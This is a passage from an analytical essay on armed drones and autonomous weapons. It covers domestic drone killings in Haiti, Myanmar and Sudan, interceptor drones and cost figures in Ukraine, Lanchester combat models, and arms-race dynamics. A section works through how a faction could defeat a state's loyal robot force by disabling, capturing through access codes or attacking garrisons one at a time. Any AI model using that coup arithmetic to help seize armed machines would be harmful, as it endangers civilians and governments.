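Batteries limit how long small drones can fly. Choussat gives a flight time of about 15 minutes for a typical attack drone carrying explosives. This short range protects people in remote areas more than residents of a capital, where a government can launch from the nearest barracks. Wind, rain and snow can also ground small drones or blind their cameras, but people can't depend on the weather for protection. In Sudan, the rainy season used to bring a lull in the ground fighting, but the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in May 2026 that drones would let the attacks continue through it, according to UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026).

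People can take shelter indoors, where most drones still cannot follow them. Nets and interceptors can protect particular buildings, although Choussat doubts they could cover a whole city. Jamming would not stop a drone that needs no link to a pilot. Shelter is of little use to protesters, who have to gather outside to be seen, but strikers can stay at home. Drones can't replace power-station engineers who refuse to work, even if they can kill them.

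### Haiti's task force

The most detailed record of a government using explosive drones at home comes from Haiti. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a task force in 2025 to fight the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The task force combines police officers with almost 200 contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, founder of the security firm Blackwater. It works outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

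Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reproduces its findings and those of UN investigators. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to gangs. By that count, about 95 percent of the dead were gang members, but no court had tried them, and the true number of civilians may be much higher. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) reports that relatives and gang members spoke of hundreds of civilian deaths.

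Human pilots fly these drones, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone until it explodes. It is less clear who approves each attack. In *Drone attacks raise serious human rights concerns and threaten children*, Amnesty International calls on the Haitian authorities to explain who operates the drones and under what law.

Haiti's campaign also shows how hard it is to kill particular people. By March 2026 it had forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daytime attacks harder for them, but it had not killed or captured a major leader. The leaders had dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. In September 2025 drones attacked a party that gang members were attending in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood. The explosions killed between three and eight children nearby, depending on the report.

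The gangs have since left some central neighbourhoods. Salvadoran troops who arrived in October 2026 also use explosive drones. A cleric told Il Post that drones had helped the police take an important checkpoint outside the capital, but he doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the neighbourhoods they had recently taken.

### Myanmar's junta

Myanmar's military, led by Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, overthrew an elected government in February 2021. It used drones to watch the protesters its soldiers were killing, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a study by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide. Armed resistance spread across the country, and in July 2024 the military set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare under an army general.

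By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 military drone strikes in Myanmar, which killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians. The count leaves out strikes during active fighting, which must explain part of the high civilian share. The attacks continued into September 2026, when a drone killed a 63-year-old woman who had fled fighting elsewhere, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Drone Attack Kills Displaced Elderly Woman in Rakhine State*. It was a first-person-view drone, which a pilot normally steers by video. ACLED also describes military drones that hover, identify targets and attack, but does not make clear whether a person or software identifies the targets.

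Drones are only part of the junta's air campaign. Conventional airstrikes were still its most frequent tactic in 2025 (The Star, *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’*, 2025). It also sends soldiers up in motorised paragliders to drop explosives. UN investigators say some pilots switch off their engines and glide in so that villagers get no warning (ABC News, *Investigators say Myanmar's military has escalated airstrikes against civilians*, 2026). The junta is short of troops, but it can evidently still find soldiers who will bomb villages from a few hundred metres or less.

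### Sudan, the Sahel and Iran

Both sides in Sudan's civil war use drones against civilians. The army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, staged a coup together in 2021 and went to war with each other in April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). Drones caused more than 1,630 of them, nearly three quarters.

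Both forces in Sudan's war have hit markets, hospitals and power stations. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* reports that in March the UN attributed at least 152 deaths in West Kordofan to the army's drones. The larger drones in this war, such as the army's Turkish Bayraktars, have human crews on the ground. Investigators can often tell which force launched an attack, but this does not establish which commander ordered it or whether he meant to hit civilians.

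The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, in the Sahel south of the Sahara, have bought Turkish drones to fight jihadists and separatists. In March 2024, Malian drone strikes killed at least 13 civilians, including seven children, in the northern village of Amasrakad. The army controlled the drones, a type that crews fly remotely.

Iran has used drones at home mainly for surveillance. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities flew them over Tehran and southern Iran to check whether women were covering their hair. Iran's best-known drone attack on domestic rivals was in Iraq, where the Revolutionary Guards struck exiled Kurdish parties in September 2022. When mass protests threatened the government in January 2026, it had enough men willing to shoot, and its forces killed thousands of people, mostly with guns.

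### What the pilots did not prevent

In most of these attacks a person steered the drone or chose its target, often while watching live video. Human control of each weapon did not protect the victims. The Haitian government, like Bahrain's monarchy, relied partly on hired foreigners.

These governments also didn't need autonomy to kill on this scale. Haiti's task force carried out an operation about once every 2.3 days, so a few pilots could have flown them all. Autonomy would matter more in a much larger attack. If one pilot can make ten attacks a day, a ruler who wants to launch 100,000 drones in a day needs 10,000 pilots, and some of them might refuse.

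These cases show little about how often drone pilots refuse to attack, because casualty counts leave out the attacks they refused to make. The victims were also mostly gang members, rebels or people living near them. None of these governments sent armed drones against a large peaceful crowd in its own capital, the situation in which soldiers have been most likely to hesitate. Autonomous weapons might make the greatest difference in that situation, but no recent case tests this.

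### Whom cheap drones have favoured

Cheap drones also arm a government's opponents, who usually have no air force. In Myanmar, both sides have used drones for years. Resistance groups began in December 2021 by adapting commercial drones made for photography and farming, and ACLED has since recorded more than 2,100 of their drone strikes.

The Myanmar resistance's greatest success was Operation 1027, which three ethnic armies launched in October 2023. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) estimates that they dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones on military positions during the campaign. By the end of 2024, resistance groups held over 40 percent of the country, and the military had stable control of only about a fifth.

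The military then copied the rebels, buying between 2,000 and 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024. It also deployed Chinese and Russian jammers and asked China to stop drone parts from reaching the rebels. A farm drone that cost the rebels $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 two years later. Many rebel drones could use only three radio channels, while the new jammers could block four. One small rebel group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground.

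By mid-2025 the military was retaking towns and highways, though it had not recovered most of the territory it had lost. Drones were one reason for its gains, along with the conscription of tens of thousands of people, more Chinese help, and a ceasefire signed by one of the three ethnic armies. The rebels can still do damage. In June 2026 a resistance group said it had destroyed a military helicopter with an explosive drone, according to Burma News International's *Mi-17 helicopter hit by drone strike in central Myanmar*.

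The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024 used explosive drones in their offensive, but in Haiti, Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs were using drones much. Cheap drones seem to favour whichever side adopts them first, and later the side with better suppliers, which is more often the government.

Unarmed protesters gain much less from drones than rebels do. Protesters can use drones to film the police, but if they use them to attack, they give up the advantages of nonviolence.

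Autonomy could help rebels by making their drones immune to jamming, which has hurt rebel forces in Myanmar. Russell thinks there is no practical way to stop autonomy software from spreading, and that governments can only restrict the machines it runs on. Rebels would still need drones, and China has already made them much harder to get in Myanmar.

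## Robots fighting robots

In combat between machines, one uncrewed machine attacks another. Neither has to be an autonomous weapon system, because people may be steering both. Governments that send drones against rebels or civilians rarely face defending machines, but Russia faces them every night over Ukraine.

Much of what news reports call robot warfare does not fit this definition, because the robots are fighting people. In an ambush that Ukraine's government described in December 2025, for example, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun disabled a Russian armoured vehicle and fired into its troop compartment. The Insider reports that drones later filmed several dead soldiers nearby. An interceptor drone that rams an attack drone over Kyiv does fit the definition, even though the attack drone usually can't fight back and may be heading for a block of flats.

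### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, which flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. It is an Iranian design now built mostly in Russia. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says in Altman's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (2026) that Ukraine destroys most Shaheds with interceptor drones. More than 150 Ukrainian companies make interceptors, and together they can build over 2,000 a day. Some models are small and protect a single area, while others resemble aeroplanes and patrol the Black Sea coast for hours until a Shahed appears.

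The Jerusalem Post reports that in early 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said interceptors accounted for about 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region and had destroyed more than 1,500 drones in a month. Individual interceptors often miss, and Zelensky put their success rate at 68 percent in October 2025. Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors* reports that the makers of one model, the Sting, said its success rate had risen from roughly 70 to 90 percent as pilots and radar crews gained experience.

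Crews can make up for misses by sending more interceptors. If each has a 68 percent chance of success, independent of the others, two will stop a Shahed about 90 percent of the time and three about 97 percent. Hrytseniuk said Ukraine hit 97 percent of the more than 1,300 drones that Russia launched in about a day in mid-May, but that figure includes hits by every kind of weapon.

Ukraine's success with interceptors did not last. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compared weekly launches with shoot-downs and found that Russian activity fell after May, once interceptors had the advantage. Russia then turned to jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder to catch. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

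In October Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all kinds and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 percent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Ukraine destroyed 89 percent of the conventional Shaheds and 66 percent of the jet-powered ones. These percentages imply that about 60 percent of the drones were jet-powered, as were roughly four fifths of those Ukraine failed to destroy.

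Ukraine has since improved. It stopped 77 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones in one week of late November (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026). In early December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure at 80 percent and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). These are all Ukraine's own counts, but they include bad months as well as good ones.

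In the bad months, Ukraine lacked enough interceptor models that could catch a jet Shahed, and the infrastructure to use them wherever the jets flew. An overall shortage of interceptors does not explain those months, because Ukrainian factories could already build almost ten times as many a day in May as the roughly 209 Shaheds Russia launched daily in October. Ukraine is also trying other machines against the jets. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports an air-defence brigade's claim that one of its ground robots shot down a jet Shahed on 23 November.

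Hrytseniuk said that crews sometimes approve each attack, but that more often the interceptor attacks unless a person stops it. Waiting for approval takes time and lowers the hit rate. An interceptor that attacks unless stopped is an autonomous weapon system if its software also selects the target. He also described pilots who can steer interceptors from any country, so people probably fly many of them most of the way. It is unclear from his account how many interceptors choose their own targets.

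### The cost of shooting down a drone

Destroying a drone costs more on average than the price of one interceptor, because some interceptors miss. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* of them on average to destroy a drone, so the average cost is the price of one interceptor divided by *p*.

| Interceptor | Price | Success rate | Average cost per drone destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
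| Cheap Ukrainian model | $1,000 | 68% | $1,500 |
| Sting | $1,400 | 90% | $1,600 |
| Merops (American) | $15,000 | 68% (assumed) | $22,000 |
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 100% (assumed) | $3 million |

A Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000 (C4ISRNET, 2026). The prices of the Merops drone and the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, come from the same source. Every drone in the table is therefore cheaper than its target, while a Patriot costs at least 60 times as much as a Shahed. Altman puts the price of a Patriot at more than $5 million, and Ukraine could build 2,000 cheap interceptors for less than that.

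Some of the favourable figures warrant caution. An American officer told Janes that Merops had destroyed about $200 million worth of Shaheds with about $15 million worth of interceptors, and that each interceptor cost around 10 percent as much as a Shahed. Taken exactly, these figures would mean that Merops used only three interceptors for every four Shaheds destroyed. The 10 percent is also far below the 30 to 50 percent that C4ISRNET's prices imply.

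Whether an interceptor is worth buying depends on more than the price of the drone it destroys. A $3 million missile is worth the money if it saves a power station, and a $1,000 interceptor is useless if no radar has found the target. But a defender who fires expensive missiles at cheap drones may run out of missiles, as the United States and its allies discovered in the Persian Gulf.

### Iran's drones and the Gulf states

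After war with Iran began in late February 2026, Iran sent waves of Shahed drones against American bases and Gulf states, and American forces fired hundreds of Patriot missiles at them. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the think tank CSIS, says that in the first week Iran used drones less to cause direct military damage than to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up costly interceptors. A Shahed therefore achieved part of its purpose if defenders fired a Patriot at it, even if the missile destroyed it.

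The US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days. At $15,000 each, they cost about $195 million, as much as 65 Patriot missiles. The Army shipped 10,000 of them to the Middle East, according to Altman's *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (2026). Ukraine also supplied interceptors to Gulf states.

FPRI (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, found that Shaheds broke through Gulf defences more often than through Ukraine's, and blames the slow adoption of Ukrainian methods. It relied partly on video footage, which is a poor measure because people are more likely to film an explosion than an interception. The shortage of Patriot missiles is better documented. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes Ukraine urgently seeking Patriots in August, after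 both wars had run down supplies. Ukraine needs them against ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop.

### Aerial drones against ground robots

Combat between machines on the ground usually consists of aerial drones ambushing ground robots. Destroyed supply robots litter the roads to the Ukrainian city of Kostiantynivka, according to CEPA. Russian crews land small drones near a road and leave them until a vehicle comes past. Ukrainian crews send ground robots with machine guns to shoot the drones before they attack.

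Machines can also disable a robot or drone without damaging it, by cutting its link to its operator. The military analyst Kyrylo Mykhailov told The Insider that interceptors can attack the drones that relay orders to ground robots. Russia places robots carrying jammers ahead of its troops, with their antennas pointing backwards, to cut off Ukrainian drones that have already flown past from their pilots.

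Robots that come under attack may still accomplish a great deal. One Ukrainian Termit laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before a barrage of Russian drones destroyed it. In November 2025 a medical battalion lost six robots trying to reach one badly wounded soldier behind Russian lines. A seventh, with an armoured capsule, hit a mine and came under drone attack, but brought him out. According to the Washington Monthly, the strike unit that Jacoby visited claims that 75 percent of its robots complete their missions.

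Fights between armed ground robots seem to be very rare, if any have happened. Aerial drones are faster and usually much cheaper, so neither army has much reason to attack a ground robot with another ground robot.

### Robot assaults on human soldiers

The best-known robot assaults in Ukraine targeted people. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces reportedly attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only ground robots and aerial drones, one of the first assaults of its kind. In the summer of 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent drones and two explosive robots against a fortified shelter. The first robot blew up the entrance, and as the second approached, the Russians inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender. Drones escorted two prisoners to the nearest Ukrainian position. Infantry waiting about five kilometres away then occupied the shelter without firing.

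In February 2026, a Ukrainian company near Kupiansk used armed robots, and others loaded with hundreds of kilograms of explosives, to clear positions held by ten Russian soldiers. According to CEPA, no Ukrainian soldier took part in the assault on the ground. Ukrainian units could then occupy the positions.

On 14 April 2026 Zelensky announced that ground robots and aerial drones had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry and without Ukrainian losses. The claim that machines had done the whole job was new, but robots had already been used in the earlier assaults, and the Lowy Institute reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January. Harding's *Rise of the machines* therefore exaggerates when it treats the April operation as the debut of robots in human warfare.

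People almost certainly steered the ground robots in these attacks, as they steer nearly all Ukrainian ones. The defenders were also human, which mattered to the outcome because fear can make a soldier surrender while he is still able to fight, and a robot will not surrender out of fear. A Ukrainian special-forces soldier told CEPA that an armed robot is probably more frightening than an infantryman in many situations.

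### Lanchester's square law

Because robots do not lose their nerve, a model in which both sides fight to the last unit may suit them better than it suits people. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published one in 1916, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of robots on two sides. Each robot on the first side destroys *a* enemy robots per unit of time, and each robot on the second destroys *b*. The losses are then

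d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*, and integrating both sides shows that

*aA*² − *bB*²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, the first side wins, because only *B* can reach zero. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of one robot multiplied by the square of the number of robots. Numbers count twice because a larger force destroys more of the enemy and also loses a smaller share of its own machines.

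Suppose 1,000 robots meet 700 equally good ones, and every ten robots destroy one enemy in each round. After the first round, 930 face 600. After the second, 870 face 507. The larger side began with 1.4 robots for each enemy robot and now has 1.7, so its advantage grows as the fight goes on. If nobody stops the fight, the larger side finishes with about 714 robots, the square root of 1,000² − 700².

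If each of the 700 were twice as effective, they would still narrowly lose. The larger side would have the square root of 1,000² − 2 × 700², or about 141, left. To win, each of the 700 would need to be more than (1,000/700)², or about 2.04, times as effective.

Even if the robots on both sides are equally good, the 700 could also win by fighting the 1,000 one group at a time. If the 1,000 arrive in three equal groups, the 700 destroy all of them and have about 396 robots left. If the 1,000 arrive in two groups of 500, the 700 destroy the first and have about 490 left, then lose to the second, which has only 100 survivors.

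### Where drone warfare departs from the law

The square law assumes that every robot can find and attack the enemy and that neither side receives reinforcements, as *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) states. It also assumes that each robot's effectiveness stays the same. Drone warfare often violates all three assumptions.

Hiding changes the mathematics most clearly. If neither side can see its targets and both fire at random into an area, each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, because a crowded area is easier to hit. MacKay shows that fighting strength is then proportional to the number of robots rather than to its square. If the two areas are the same size, 1,000 robots beat 700 equally effective ones with 300 left. If the 700 are twice as effective, they win with 200 left, whereas they would lose under the square law. Better machines are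 therefore worth more when both sides are well hidden.

Jamming can take much of a remotely controlled force out of a battle at once, but the effect may disappear when crews change their equipment. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) writes that both armies in Ukraine often adapt to each other's innovations in less than twelve weeks. A software update can also improve a whole fleet overnight. If an update raised the effectiveness of the 700 from 2 to 2.1 times that of their enemies, they would win with about 118 left instead of losing.

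Resupply matters more the longer the fighting lasts. An army that loses 300 drones a day and receives 300 new ones does not shrink. In such a war, factory output can matter more than the number of drones an army starts with.

Another problem is that many drones fly only once. Lanchester assumed a steady stream of fire, but Davis argues that drones behave more like salvos of missiles, which arrive together and which the defender can shoot down. An interceptor that destroys itself on impact can destroy at most one enemy, so the number of attackers that get through is roughly the number sent minus the number of successful interceptions. If 1,000 interceptors with a 68 percent success rate face 700 attack drones, and crews send another interceptor at the same drone only after a miss, they destroy about 680 and about 20 get through.

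For salvos, Davis recommends a model by the naval officer Wayne Hughes, whose advice has been summed up as "fire effectively first". Suppose 8 launch vehicles face 10 identical ones. Each can launch three accurate drones at a time and shoot down two incoming ones, and one hit destroys a vehicle. If both sides fire together, the 10 send 30 drones, the 8 stop 16, and the remaining 14 are more than enough to destroy all 8. The larger side loses only four vehicles. But the smaller side wins if it fires first. It destroys four vehicles before the enemy responds, loses two to the reply, and destroys the last six with its second salvo.

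An attacker may not need to defeat the defending machines. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a swarm that flies around the defenders to reach a valuable target behind them. Similarly, a Shahed drone sent to hit a power station succeeds if it gets there, whatever happens to the interceptors.

There is little evidence on how well any of these models would predict a battle between robots. According to MacKay, Lanchester's equations fit the records of large battles such as Kursk in 1943 rather poorly. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) points out that even an experiment with real drones may not test the models' assumptions about losses, because software usually decides which drones count as destroyed. The models are much more useful for seeing what an advantage depends on than for forecasting who will win.

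### A divided robot force

The same arithmetic applies if a country's own robots fight one another. Suppose a faction has gained control of 40 of every 100 robots, and the other 60 remain loyal to the government. If all of them fight at once and are equally good, the government wins with about 45 left.

Suppose the faction disables half the loyal robots before the fighting starts. It then has 40 robots against 30, and it wins with about 26 left, the square root of 40² − 30². Disabling slightly more than a third of the loyal robots would have been enough to win.

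Surprise could help the faction even if it disabled none of the loyal robots. If the 60 loyal robots are in three garrisons of 20, and the faction attacks one garrison at a time with all 40 of its robots, it destroys all three and has 20 left. This works only if each garrison stays where it is while the others fall, so the government can prevent it by bringing its robots together in time. It may not manage that if it is still working out which orders are genuine.

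Access codes could be more useful than firepower. Suppose a faction has 40 robots and the government has 60. If the faction disables ten of the government's robots, it has 40 against 50 and still loses. If it takes command of those ten instead, it has 50 against 50, because each captured robot also adds to its own force. The government benefits in the same way if its engineers can recover control of captured machines.

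Each side would also have to tell its own robots from the enemy's identical ones. The robots might carry the same markings and answer the same recognition signals, since one army bought them all. A robot that cannot tell the two sides apart may hold its fire or attack its own side, and Lanchester's equations account for neither possibility.

Repairs could reverse the result. If mechanics repair the government's 30 disabled robots after the faction has won, those 30 would face the faction's surviving 26, and the government would win with about 14 left. The faction therefore has to destroy or capture the disabled robots, or seize the workshops, before the mechanics finish.

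These examples use 100 robots, but the proportions would be the same for 10,000. A faction with 40 percent of the force could lose badly or win comfortably depending on what happened in the first hours, so an officer deciding which side to join would learn little from counting the robots on each.

### After one side loses all its robots

If states could settle a conflict by having robots fight each other, nobody would have to die in it. But if two states send only robots and one side loses all of its robots, that side can surrender, build more, or send people.

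Surrender makes sense for the side whose robots lose if it expects to lose the war anyway and can tolerate the winner's terms. But an agreement to accept the result is hard to enforce. Herodotus tells how Sparta and Argos, in the sixth century BC, agreed to settle a border dispute with 300 champions on each side. Two Argives and one Spartan survived, both cities claimed victory, and their full armies then fought the battle the agreement was supposed to prevent.

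Naval history is a closer comparison, because a fleet, like a robot force, is expensive equipment that a country can lose in an afternoon. Russia made peace with Japan in September 1905, less than four months after losing most of a fleet at Tsushima. Russia had also lost on land and faced a revolution at home, and the war was over territory far from its main cities. Napoleon lost a fleet at Trafalgar in 1805 but fought on for almost ten years, since he still had an army. States seem more likely to stop fighting after such a loss when the stakes are limited and they have few other ways to continue.

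If the losing side decides to build more robots, its factories become targets, which endangers the people who work there. Russia assembles Shaheds at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, where new buildings went up quickly in 2026, according to Harasym and colleagues. In April 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack on the site hit a workers' hostel and injured about a dozen people. Ukraine has also attacked the industries that fund and fuel the war, where people also work. Its long-range weapons have knocked out more than a third of Russia's oil-refining capacity, the Washington Monthly reports.

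Operators are targets for the same reason. Russia's drone forces had about 101,000 personnel in April 2026 and planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in The Insider. Killing an experienced crew may weaken the enemy more than destroying its drone, and Russia has a specialised formation, Rubikon, to hunt Ukrainian drone crews. Moving crews farther back makes them safer but spreads the fighting over a larger populated area.

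The last option is to send people. Ukraine turned to robots partly because it was short of soldiers, and a state short of robots could turn to soldiers. It might do so even before its robots ran out. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone-development centre, has complained that robots are so valuable to Russian commanders that they find it easier to risk a soldier's life, according to The Insider. Commanders will send machines first only if they have machines to spare or value their soldiers more than the machines.

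Cheap robots may also make civilians more attractive targets. A state fights to make its enemy give something up, and losing a thousand $1,000 drones puts little pressure on a government. Power cuts and civilian deaths put more pressure on it, although they can also harden resistance. h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) links to a count of 534 civilians killed by Russian strikes on Ukraine in October, a total not limited to drone strikes. Iranian drones killed six American soldiers and one French soldier in the Gulf war, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*.

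The war in Ukraine has involved more robots than any other war in history, and it has been extremely bloody. Harding cites a western estimate that Russia has lost just under 500,000 soldiers, and reports that more than 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers have been killed. These figures show that the killing can continue even when millions of drones are used, but they don't show what a fully automated war would look like, because most of the fighting has been between people.

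### Whether machine losses prevent revenge

On the other hand, losing machines instead of soldiers may make a conflict less likely to escalate. When Jacoby watched the three explosive carts blow up, the commander in charge shrugged and told her, "It's only three machines." No family held a funeral, and nobody in the room called for revenge. If soldiers had died, their friends might have wanted to kill someone in return, and politicians might have found it harder to compromise. Governments can also keep quiet about a lost machine more easily than about a dead soldier.

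Robots also save lives when they take a soldier's place on a dangerous road. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says robots have saved lives more than 22,000 times, a figure that apparently counts every mission as one life saved. Many of the soldiers they replaced would have survived the trip, so the true number must be far lower. It could still be large, because Russian drones destroy many supply robots.

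But a government also has less reason to stop fighting when its losses cause no grief. Public anger over casualties has helped end wars, as it did in the United States over Vietnam. A government that loses only machines can continue for as long as it can pay for replacements, and its enemy may then look for a target that is harder to replace. Machine losses probably make revenge less likely after a single incident, but over a long war they might prolong the fighting as much as they calm it.

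Combat between robots is most likely to stay bloodless in small disputes, such as one over an uninhabited reef, where neither side would have sent soldiers anyway. It is least likely to stay bloodless in a coup, because plotters and government leaders alike may face prison or execution if their robots lose. The losing side would have strong reasons to call on any people still willing to fight for it.

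## Arms races and accidental escalation between automated forces

A government that sees its rival buying combat robots by the hundred thousand has to decide how to respond long before any of them fight. It can buy more of its own, let its machines act with less human approval, or do neither and accept the risk. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race, and that the resulting forces could start a war nobody had chosen.

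The argument relies on a Cold War distinction between arms-race instability, in which one side's deployments prompt larger deployments by the other, and crisis instability, in which the weapons give each side reason to strike first or quickly. Missiles with several warheads, which both superpowers deployed in the 1970s, caused both. Each side built more warheads to keep up, and because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, whoever fired first would have gained a large advantage.

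### Why automated forces might race

Altmann and Sauer begin with the time that human control takes. A remotely controlled weapon loses a little time while signals travel to its operator and back, and much more while the operator thinks. If two otherwise equal machines fight, the one that does not wait for a person will usually act first. A state whose rival has removed human control from its weapons therefore has a strong reason to do the same. In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate such decisions to machines.

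Other states could also follow the leader cheaply. Autonomy is mostly software, which spies can steal and anyone can copy, while a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and a large state programme. Civilian industry pays for much of the rest of the technology. The price of laser sensors for self-driving cars, for example, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing armed drones could build autonomous weapons of some military value. No leader could expect to stay ahead for long, so each new deployment would prompt others.

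The argument that entry is cheap applies better to crude weapons than to large forces. A state that steals a program still needs factories, batteries and trained mechanics, and Myanmar's rebels found that a supplier can cut off drones much more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading. Copying lets many states start an arms race, but only a few can field enough machines to keep up.

### Programmes and policies since 2017

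American policy allows autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but it refused to let the company write a ban on them into their contract.

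The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026 and more than $50 billion for fiscal 2027. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has called military AI a race that will be won by speed. Lawfare quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not do what people intend. Altmann and Sauer predicted a similar attitude.

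China displayed armed robot dogs, uncrewed combat aircraft and large submarine drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. At the UN talks in Geneva it has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal described these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started, so a swarm with an off switch could be acceptable. Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that each state should decide what human control means. It made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2025, and Ukrainian investigators believe that some Russian drones now choose their own targets.

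Ukraine has given machines the most control in air defence, where many interceptor drones attack unless a person stops them. The need to react quickly explains this well, but engineers have added autonomy to attack drones at the front mainly because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Altmann and Sauer were therefore right that armies would move towards autonomy, but competition in speed has driven only part of that move so far.

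### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, thinks the phrase "AI arms race" misleads people. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, two rivals of roughly comparable strength push each other to increase it by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race.

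According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, military spending in 2024 rose by 5.7 percent in the United States and 7 percent in China after inflation, below Wallace's threshold. It rose by 38 percent in Russia and 28 percent in Germany, well above the threshold, although most of that money did not go to robots. In January 2026 President Trump called for an American military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 50 percent more than the year before. That would put the United States well above the threshold, but China's announced budget has grown by only about 7 percent a year since 2022.

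Autonomy still accounts for a small share of American military spending. The $13.4 billion request for 2026 was a little over 1 percent of the total, and the request for 2027 would bring that to between 3 and 4 percent of a much larger total. Wallace's test may also be a poor way to detect a race in cheap weapons, because two states could each build millions of drones in response to the other without much effect on their budgets. Seven million drones at $500 each, roughly what Ukraine is making this year, would cost $3.5 billion, about a third of one percent of American military spending.

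Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. He expects it to do harm by speeding up warfare until people cannot follow it and by tempting armies to skip tests. Both could happen even with quite modest spending, so whether the competition counts as an arms race matters less than whether states can stop themselves from removing people from combat decisions.

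### A choice between two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep people in control of their combat robots or remove them. If both keep people, each scores 0. If only one removes them, it gains *g* from its greater speed but loses *c* from the resulting accidents and loss of control, and its slower rival loses *L*. If both remove people, neither is faster, and each loses *d* from accidents, including those that happen when the two forces meet. The table gives state A's score first.

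| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 0, 0 | −*L*, *g* − *c* |
| A removes people | *g* − *c*, −*L* | −*d*, −*d* |

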